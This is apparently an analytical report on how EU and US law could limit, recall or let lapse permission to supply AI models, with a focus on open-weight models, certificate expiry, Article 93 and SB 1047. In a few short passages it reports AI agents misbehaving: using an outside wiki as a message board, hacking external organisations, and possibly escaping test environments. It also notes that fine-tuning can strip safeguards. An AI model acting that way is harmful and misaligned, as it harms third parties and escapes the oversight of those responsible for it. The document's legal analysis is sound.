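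Longpre and colleagues counted a download in their main analysis only if it came within a year of the model's creation. This limit is sensible for measuring popularity, but it excludes the downloads that would show whether people still use old models. Including those downloads would overstate use, because some come from software that nobody has updated.

The limit depends on when someone created the page, so re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 counted as new even though the model dates from 2022. Two pages with its name, one marked as an archive, accounted for 3.5% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single entry, accounted for 2.8%.

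According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the public counter on each model's page counts every request for certain files, including requests that only ask for information about a file without fetching it. Longpre and colleagues had better data, which counted each user at most once per model per day. But their data leaves out models that were no longer public when they collected it, so it cannot show what happened to downloads of withdrawn models.

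All-time totals are a poor guide too, because they can only rise. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from 2023, was still among the ten most-downloaded models of its size in May 2026, with 31.2 million downloads, but many of those may be years old. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the site's top 25 by August, a finding that probably calls for the same caution.

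Hugging Face's download counts leave out some use. People can get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and cloud companies can keep their own copies for customers. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of machines, which still counts as one download. Downloads of an old model may fall because people have stopped using it, or because those who want it already have the file.

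## Expired certificates in EU product law

The AI Act already sets an end date for certificates, so it is the best place to look for how expiry would affect a product containing an open-weight model. No certificate under the Act is known to have expired yet. Medical device certificates, however, began to expire in large numbers in the early 2020s, and the EU had to decide what to do about them.

### Which AI systems need a certificate

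Under Article 44, in the text published by the European Commission, a certificate is valid for the period it states, up to five years for AI systems covered by Annex I and up to four for those covered by Annex III. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys and medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as biometrics, education and employment. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, each after a re-assessment.

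A notified body can also suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate early if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. The body has to give reasons and act proportionately, and the provider can appeal.

A provider could lose its certificate because of problems at the notified body that issued it, even if its AI system had not changed. If the body closes, its certificates may stay valid for nine months, but only if another notified body has agreed in writing to take over, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*. The new body must complete a full assessment within that time.

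Most uses listed in Annex III do not involve a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk systems for education or employment, for example, check their own systems through a procedure called internal control, so there is no notified body's certificate to expire.

Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised) or common specifications, which the Commission can issue instead. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

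European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for harmonised standards and that only one, on quality management, had come out. A biometric provider seeking an assessment today would probably need a notified body, but this could change before the rules take effect.

For Annex I products, the AI requirements become part of whatever assessment the product already needs. A medical device containing AI goes through the medical device procedure, with some additions. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise this arrangement, arguing that risk classes written for ordinary products do not adequately reflect the risks of AI. They work at Germany's accreditation body, which checks the organisations that do such assessments. Their criticism matters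 for open weights because the need for a certificate depends on the product and its use, not on how capable or dangerous the model is.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union (the Digital Omnibus on AI), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It did not change the start date of Article 44, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 44 therefore currently limits certificates for requirements that do not yet apply.

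A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date needs no certificate for it until the provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### A system with a purpose, not a set of weights

A notified body assesses an AI system for its intended purpose. The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system for design, development and testing.

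The weights are one component of the product a notified body examines. A face recognition product also needs camera images, a database of people to look for, a threshold for declaring a match, and usually a screen on which a guard confirms it. With a lower threshold, the same weights would produce more false matches. A notified body could reasonably certify one product and refuse another that contains the same weights, and the expiry of the first product's certificate would not change the second product's legal position.

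A bare weights file often has no intended purpose in this sense. Its publisher may describe it as suitable for research, translation, coding and much else, without specifying the conditions of use. The company that builds a product with the weights supplies those details, and the certificate depends on them.

### The open-source exemption and new providers

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the entire Act, with three exceptions. The main one is for systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk. The others are for systems covered by Article 5, which bans certain practices, or by Article 50, which requires transparency about such things as AI-generated content.

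The exemption therefore depends on the use as well as the licence. A hobbyist can publish an image-recognition program under an open-source licence without needing a certificate. A company that turns that program into a product for identifying people in security video cannot rely on the exemption, even if it gives the product away under the same licence. The exemption also concerns AI systems, whereas general-purpose models have separate duties.

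When EU lawmakers added a new ban to Article 5, they evidently accepted that someone who publishes an AI system can do less about misuse than a company that hosts its own. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to supply an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards, even under an open-source licence. But a recital, part of the introduction that explains the law, calls only for reasonable corrections after reported misuse, taking into account how the provider distributes the system, "such as open-source releases". It suggests that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could also track and report misuse.

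The European Commission's *Article 25* determines who is responsible after other people change or rebrand a system. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of some other AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

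The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its present user keeps using it. Systems that keep learning after release are exempt if the provider planned and documented the changes in advance.

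Fine-tuning could easily count as a substantial modification, since it can change a system's accuracy or what it refuses to do. It is uncertain which changes count as substantial. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, was still preparing guidelines in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

EU law is clearer about derivatives. As with a redesigned helmet, the original certificate does not cover a substantially modified system, and the modifier is responsible for a new assessment.

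### A lapse in 2032

A hypothetical example shows what each party would have to do. A company sells warehouses software that searches recorded security video to check whether people they have banned have come back. The software uses an open-weight vision model that the company downloaded and left unchanged.

Identifying people at a distance without their active involvement is remote biometric identification, so the product falls under Annex III. Assume that data protection law allows it and that the standards needed for internal control are still incomplete in 2028. A notified body assesses the product and issues a four-year certificate on 1 June 2028, and the company makes its first sale that month. The company applies for renewal too late, and the certificate lapses at the end of 31 May 2032.

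From 1 June, the provider should stop supplying the software to new customers. Article 44 does not state this explicitly, but as Jacobs and colleagues explain, the Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone places a high-risk system on the market or puts it into service. An expired certificate no longer proves that the software has passed that assessment.

The company can resume sales by completing the re-assessment. It can also do so by applying the harmonised standards in full, if they exist by then, and switching to internal control, which requires no certificate from a notified body. Expiry alone does not oblige it to recall anything. Until it has taken one of these routes, it can still fix small bugs for existing customers, but a substantial modification would need a new assessment.

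**Existing customers.** A warehouse that installed the software in 2029 can keep using it after the certificate expires. The warehouse still has the ordinary duties of a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system professionally. An authority could order a recall if it found that the software was dangerous or broke the rules. Some customers would switch anyway, perhaps because an insurer asked about the certificate. A customer that fine-tuned the software on its own video might become a provider and need its own assessment, whether or not the company had renewed its certificate.

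The publisher of the base vision model can leave the weights on its page after the certificate expires. It never held the certificate, and the notified body did not assess the base model separately.

The publisher may still have a duty under Article 25, which requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the rule would work if the provider had downloaded the weights without contacting the publisher. The duty comes from the model's use in the product, not from the certificate's expiry.

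Someone who downloaded the same model weights to sort holiday photographs does not have to do anything, because the Act's obligations for deployers do not apply to purely personal use.

A stranger who used the weights to build a rival product for warehouses would be a provider and need an assessment. A business that built a similar tool for its own cameras would too, because the Act counts supply for one's own use as putting a system into service. But both would have needed the assessment on 31 May as well. They lose nothing when the other company's certificate ends, because it never gave them permission.

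### What happened when medical device certificates ran out

Certificates for medical devices also last at most five years, under Article 56 of the Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). This law replaced two older directives and required manufacturers to get existing devices certified again under stricter rules. Old certificates remained usable for a time, but notified bodies could not handle all the applications before those certificates expired. Many manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, were not ready either, according to the recitals reproduced by EU Monitor.

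In December 2022, the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member states' representatives and chaired by the Commission, published a non-binding position paper on devices whose old certificates expired before the new ones were ready. MDCG (2022) treated these devices as non-compliant, which normally meant the manufacturer could no longer place them on the market.

The paper also described how the manufacturer could keep selling the device. A national authority would review incident reports and recent audits. If it found no unacceptable risk, it could give the manufacturer a fixed period, generally no more than 12 months, to obtain the new certificate. During that period the manufacturer could supply the device with its usual CE marking, which indicates conformity.

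This route was only for manufacturers that had not completed the new assessment in time. A manufacturer could not use it if a notified body had suspended or withdrawn the old certificate, or if the device's design or purpose had changed significantly. The manufacturer normally also needed a signed agreement with a notified body for the new assessment. If new evidence showed an unacceptable risk, the authority was to end the arrangement.

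Three months later, Regulation (EU) 2023/607 changed the dates themselves. It came into force on 20 March 2023 and extended the validity of old certificates and revived many that had already expired, on certain conditions. ANM, Romania's medicines agency, says the EU adopted it because of an imminent risk of device shortages and a public health crisis. The new deadlines are the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and many implants, and the end of 2028 for most others (MDCG, 2024). By June 2023, the MDCG considered its earlier guidance "not relevant any more" except in very unusual cases (MDCG, 2023).

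Notified bodies did not have to change the dates on the certificates, according to the UK government's *Guidance on registration of medical devices*. A hospital could therefore have a certificate that looked expired but was legally valid. "Valid until" dates copied onto model pages could mislead people in the same way.

The EU's 2023 regulation also abolished the "sell-off" deadline, after which distributors could no longer supply their remaining stock of devices that manufacturers had already placed on the market (Portolano Cavallo, 2023). The deadline applied to stock that had not yet reached users, so a hospital did not have to discard a scanner it was already using.

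Expiry still gave manufacturers that wanted to keep selling a strong reason to meet the conditions for more time. But a developer whose open-weight model is five years old has usually moved on to newer ones, and may not care if it can no longer supply the old one.

Letting certificates expire is also politically difficult. When expiry threatened to take away products that hospitals needed, the EU postponed it. For many devices, the original dates would probably have held if there had been enough notified bodies. But AI assessment has a similar bottleneck, and the EU has already postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because standards and national authorities were not ready. A regulator that planned to let a popular model's certificate lapse should expect the model's users to ask for more time.

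### What counts as a unit of a file

Selling off old stock is tolerable for medical devices because the stock runs out. A distributor with 400 infusion pumps can sell only 400, whereas a website with one copy of a weights file can supply copies indefinitely.

EU product law applies to each unit separately. A manufacturer needs a valid certificate for each new helmet it places on the market, even if 50,000 identical ones are already in use. The 2026 amendment applies similar language to AI. The Official Journal of the European Union distinguishes an "individual unit" of a high-risk system from its "type and model" when explaining the exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the rules applied, it can keep supplying others of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

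This makes sense for a machine that contains AI, but it is less clear what counts as a unit of a downloadable file. "Placing on the market" means the first supply in the Union, and there are two ways to apply that definition to a download page.

Each download might count as a separate unit, in which case the publisher would be placing a new unit on the market each time and would have to stop when the certificate expired. Alternatively, the published file might be a single unit, which the publisher placed on the market on the day of the upload. Later downloads would then resemble a distributor's sales of old stock, and even the publisher might not have to remove the file after the certificate expired.

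Suppose 100,000 people download a certified system before its certificate expires, and another 5,000 would download it afterwards. Expiry blocks those 5,000 downloads if each download counts as a separate unit, but none if the file itself is the unit. In both cases, the first 100,000 keep their copies.

Counting downloads seems closer to the purpose of an expiry date, since otherwise a provider could avoid the date by uploading its product early. But it would not settle what happens to copies on other sites. Under the Act, something is made available on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company that hosts files as a business may well meet this test, but a hobbyist who re-uploads a model, as alpindale did with WizardLM-2, may not.

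A person who copies the model file onto ten of their own computers is not supplying it to anyone. Lawmakers never had to address this for helmets, because an owner cannot copy a helmet.

This is partly hypothetical, because the Act does not require a notified body's certificate for model weights alone. It could matter in practice if someone offers a complete high-risk system for download, such as an open-source version of the video search software.

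### An end date for maintenance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as routers, phones and commercial software. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Article 13 puts an end date on the manufacturer's duty to deal with security vulnerabilities. The duty lasts for a "support period", which is normally at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year in which the period ends.

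Unlike the expiry of a certificate, which takes away a permission, the end of a support period releases the manufacturer from a duty. An owner can keep using an unsupported router, but nobody has to repair it any more.

Both dates can apply to one product. The video search software would probably fall under the Cyber Resilience Act too, and the 2026 amendment confirms that meeting that law's cybersecurity requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's. A customer who bought the software in May 2032, just before the certificate lapsed, would normally be entitled to security fixes until May 2037. The company could therefore have to maintain the software for up to five years after it can no longer sell it.

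A support period suits published weights better than an expiring permission, because the publisher can provide support without controlling anyone else's copy. The publisher could promise to investigate reported flaws, publish warnings and release corrected weights until, say, June 2031. A hospital using the model would then know when to have a replacement ready. The Cyber Resilience Act would not force most publishers to do this. It largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it is uncertain whether a weights file alone counts as a product with digital elements.

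Maintaining a model is also harder than maintaining a router. A security update usually fixes a particular flaw and leaves the rest of the router working as before. Corrected weights may change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to the flaw, so a careful user has to retest the whole model before switching.

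## EU duties for general-purpose models that have already been published

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties, some of which continue after they have published the weights. This makes the rules closer to a support period than to a certificate. A provider needs no document from a notified body to supply such a model, so there is no certificate to expire.

### Duties in place of a certificate

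Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rough test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and was trained with more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as an addition). The final version covers fewer models than a draft that set the figure at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

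These rules do not cover models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, however much computing power their training took. One of the Commission's examples is a text-to-speech model. The rules would therefore probably not apply to VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that Microsoft withdrew in 2025 after finding misuse.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

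- keep technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced models and could affect the EU on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

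artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists what these providers owe on top of the ordinary duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses, and they must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, supply or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. They also have to protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattacks.

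### What open-source providers are spared

Providers of open-source models do not have to write either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data or how the developer obtained it.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence fails this test, as does one that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. The licence may forbid some dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. The provider also cannot charge for the model, and the Commission treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements.

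The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and the economy, and that their publication already makes them fairly transparent. Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous a model is. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, publishing its architecture does not make the attack harder.

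A provider whose model passes the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the class because it is not among the most advanced, but cannot use the model's safeguards as grounds for exclusion. This rule is sensible for open-weight models because other people can remove the safeguards.

### What a provider still owes after the upload

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through its "development, market availability, and use". If the provider later fine-tunes the model or publishes corrected weights, the Commission normally considers the result a further stage of the same model.

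The provider must keep any required documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, and the copyright policy continues to apply. For models with systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing those risks. It can do this through continuous work combined with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. These reviews resemble the re-assessment that an expiring certificate would require, but missing a review does not by itself end anyone's permission to supply the model.

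Publishing a model's weights changes what the provider can do to meet each duty. Evaluation gets easier in one respect, because the AI Office or an independent researcher can download the file and test it years later, even if the provider refuses to help. Protecting the weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them.

Incident reporting becomes harder once a model's weights are published. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, as Cornelißen recounts in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A company can search its records when its own agents misbehave, but if a stranger's copy of an open-weight model does something similar, the provider may learn about it from the news, if at all.

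The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Providers that follow it can show compliance more simply. Others have to explain what they do instead, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Özcan and colleagues report that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. It therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. This is realistic, but developers finish most of that work by the time they upload the model. Although the duty formally lasts for the model's whole life, for open-weight models it is mainly a duty to prepare well for release.

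The extra duties may also end while people are still using the model. They apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise. If the Commission designated a model individually, the provider can request a reassessment after six months by giving new reasons. Providers of models above the 10^25 threshold normally contest the classification when they notify the Commission, but the Commission can change the threshold. A model that was among the most advanced in 2026 may no longer be by 2030, and its provider may then have fewer duties even though every copy works as before.

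### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest power over a published model. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request.

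Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal or recall, and does not limit those measures to models with systemic risk. As the article is worded, the Commission could request the recall of a fairly small open-source model, though it would have to show that the request was necessary and appropriate.

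Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

It is unclear what recalling a model means, because the Act as adopted in 2024 defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Its definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" cover both AI systems and general-purpose models (Article 3, European Commission online copy).

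The definitions written for AI systems fit a weights file badly. A recall is meant to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. But someone who sends back a weights file can keep a copy, and only the person who holds a copy can disable it or take it out of service. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so even a perfect recall would not cover hobbyists.

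The table gives one interpretation of what the Commission could reasonably ask for. The Act does not list these steps.

| Measure | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Limit which features or customers the provider serves in the EU | Block downloads from the EU on the provider's own page |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model to new customers | Delete the official download and ask other sites to remove their copies |
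| Recall | Switch the model off for existing customers | Ask known users to stop, publish a warning and offer a replacement |

Each step works for a hosted model, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5, but the second and third steps depend on other people's cooperation once the weights are published. Since the definitions require only a measure "aiming" at the result, a provider could probably comply by making a serious attempt, even if most copies stayed in use. A demand to retrieve every copy would be hard to defend as appropriate, because nobody could meet it.

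Article 93 also covers only providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is the provider, and the site is not. Someone who only re-uploads the file is probably not a provider either, because they neither developed the model nor were the first to supply it. The Commission could ask a developer to contact Hugging Face, but it would need another law to order Hugging Face to act.

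### Emergency orders before and after release

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. Under Article 5(3), the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and there is initial evidence that the provider broke the Act. The measures can include preventing a model from being made available.

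Such an order would be useful at any time for a hosted model, but for open weights it would be most useful before the upload. People copied WizardLM-2 within hours, and the Commission is unlikely to find initial evidence, draft a decision and deliver it that quickly.

The Commission may learn of a very large model before its weights are published. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations, and the guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If a company makes this estimate on 1 February and plans to publish the weights on 1 July, the Commission should know about the model by 15 February and have four and a half months to ask questions and, if necessary, stop the release.

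Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It is less certain that the Commission could block a release because a developer had broken a provider's duties. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so the developer could argue that it is not yet a provider. The Commission could answer that the duties to notify and to deal with risks from development make sense only if they apply before release. For models below the threshold, the developer normally has no duty to notify, so the Commission may not hear of the model until it is released.

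The regulation also allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the risks the model poses in the EU change significantly. This suits open weights quite well, because new tools or fine-tuning methods can make an old model more dangerous without anyone changing its published weights. But a reopened case would still be about fining the provider.

### Two ways to count five years

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the day of the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues or is repeated, the five years start when it stops.

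The deadline for published weights depends on whether publication is a single act or continues for as long as the download page is up. For example, a developer might upload a model with systemic risk on 1 March 2027 without assessing the risks, and delete the download page on 1 March 2031.

If publication is a single act, the developer's conduct took place in March 2027, and the Commission has until March 2032 to act. The term "placing on the market" supports this reading because it covers only the first supply. So does the Commission's own example of a model uploaded "for the first time" to a public repository.

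If the page counts as continuing supply, the conduct stopped in March 2031 and the Commission has until March 2036. The Act supports this reading by defining making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use, which the developer does each time someone new downloads the file. If the developer never deleted the page, the five years would never begin. Copies on other people's pages should not matter, because the rule concerns the provider's own conduct.

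Each formal step by the Commission, such as a request for information, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, apart from time spent in court.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle authoritatively which reading is correct, and the answer may differ from duty to duty. A failure to publish a training summary continues until the provider publishes one, however the law treats the upload. Taken literally, the Commission's broad view of the lifecycle could make some duties last as long as other people use the model, but a court might hesitate to fine a company for use it could not stop.

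If leaving a model's page up counts as continuing supply, the period for fining the developer starts when the page is deleted, so a developer that broke the rules has a reason to delete it. If publication is a single act, leaving the page up does not extend the period for fining the original release.

The five-year limit covers fines, and Article 93 has no similar limit. The Commission could apparently ask a provider to withdraw a nine-year-old model, and a refusal would be new conduct that starts a new five-year period.

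### Who answers for a modified model

Under the guidelines, someone who changes a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

If training the base model took 3×10^24 operations, a company that modifies it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model once the modification passes a threshold of 10^24 operations. A company that trains the model further with 1.2×10^24 operations would therefore become a provider. Fine-tuning with 10^21 operations uses a thousandth of the threshold, so a thousand companies could each do it without any of them becoming a provider.

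If the person changing the model does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a base model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 for one without. The fine-tune with 10^21 operations is well below both.

A new provider's duties usually cover only the modification. For example, the provider must document the changes and the new training data. If the base model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider takes on all the extra duties.

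This rule keeps small developers out of a regime meant for large ones, and the Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. But it is a poor measure of danger. Hostile fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing, while extra training that uses far more might only improve its performance in Finnish. The general test could still cover a dangerous change that takes little computing, because the one-third figure is only an indication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they pass one third.

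The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee at least some effects of smaller modifications, has some responsibility for them, and should consider before release what a fine-tune that uses little compute could do.

WizardLM-2 shows a gap in this arrangement. Microsoft's team made it from another developer's model. Unless the team used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which seems unlikely, Microsoft would not count as WizardLM-2's provider under the guidelines. The Commission would then have no basis under Article 93 for asking Microsoft to withdraw it, and the original developer never controlled the page where Microsoft published it.

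The same is true of most of the 113,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, and many of their pages give too little information to trace their origin. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, is treated separately, and the computing used for the older model does not count towards the new one's total. A distilled copy of a model with systemic risk can therefore fall below 10^25 operations, although the Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk.

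Responsibility can also move when a developer clearly bars people from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. It has the weights but may have no records of the training data it must now summarise.

### Models published before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is stricter than the rule for high-risk systems, most of which can stay on the market indefinitely without complying if their design does not change significantly.

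Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. If a provider misses this deadline, the Commission can demand compliance, impose a fine or ask the provider to withdraw the model, but the model does not automatically lose any legal status.

The Commission does not expect providers to retrain an old model, or try to make it forget part of its data, if this is impossible for past actions or if information about the data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary. This is a reasonable compromise for a model with published weights, because retraining would produce a new file and leave existing copies unchanged.

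The guidelines do not cover models whose makers have abandoned them. Suppose a start-up published a language model in 2024, deleted the model's page in 2026 and no longer employs anyone who worked on it. The model was on the market before August 2025, so the start-up appears to have until August 2027 to publish a training summary. It could argue that it no longer supplies the model. The Commission could reply that a model's lifecycle includes its use, and that people still use copies of this one.

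If the start-up has closed, there may be nobody left to ask. Open-source providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there unless their model has systemic risk, so the Commission might not have a contact in the EU. A certificate would not solve this, because a company that no longer exists cannot renew one and loses nothing when it lapses. But a buyer could see that the certificate had expired, whereas the AI Act does not require anyone to mark an abandoned model as unsupported.

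### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other providers' models.

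Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Some requests concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had misbehaved outside the company, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The incidents, which did not involve published weights, raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

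As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a fine, interim order or Article 93 request against the provider of an open-weight model. Some of the 30 or more providers that received questions may well publish weights, but a request for information does not mean the Commission suspects a breach. Enforcement began only four months ago, so the lack of a case is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat open weights, but it does mean nobody has yet had to decide what recalling them would involve.

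## US exemptions for published weights, and orders against services that host them

The European Commission can ask a developer to recall a published model, but US rules have mostly not covered models after publication. Between 2024 and 2026, US lawmakers and officials drew up three sets of rules for powerful AI models, and each left out either published weights or the copies a developer no longer controls. A governor vetoed the first, the government began to rescind the second before companies had to comply, and the third is voluntary.

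Despite these exemptions, expiry could have some effect, because a government could act against the companies that store and run models for other people, and most users depend on those companies.

### The shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown."

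A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This limit mattered because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. If a stranger had downloaded a published model, the developer could have completed a full shutdown while the stranger's copy kept running.

The bill gives no reason for the limit, but it was probably included because no developer can promise to stop copies on other people's machines, so a wider duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing these models' weights. The bill's supporters denied wanting such a ban. According to their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could still open-source a model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities.

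Instead, the bill addressed copies held by others by restricting the model's release. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban covered derivatives outside the developer's control. The developer's testing plan also had to explain how it assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

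SB 1047 would have required something like certificate renewal. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year for as long as the model remained in public use, which could have meant decades for published weights. A developer that stopped sending statements would have risked a lawsuit, but people holding copies of the model would not have had to stop using them.

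Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open weights or the shutdown clause, so the veto is not evidence that either was unpopular.

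### Why the 2025 export rule left published weights alone

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2025, required companies to get a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Recipients based in close partner countries such as Japan and Germany could qualify for an exception, but the Bureau would normally refuse licences for most others.

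The Bureau was this strict because weights are easy to copy. It warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that the weights would be difficult to contain after a single leak. Yet a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which would make them available to everyone, including terrorists.

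The Bureau said it accepted this because no published model was known to have passed 10^26 operations, and the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It had concluded that "for now" the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves.

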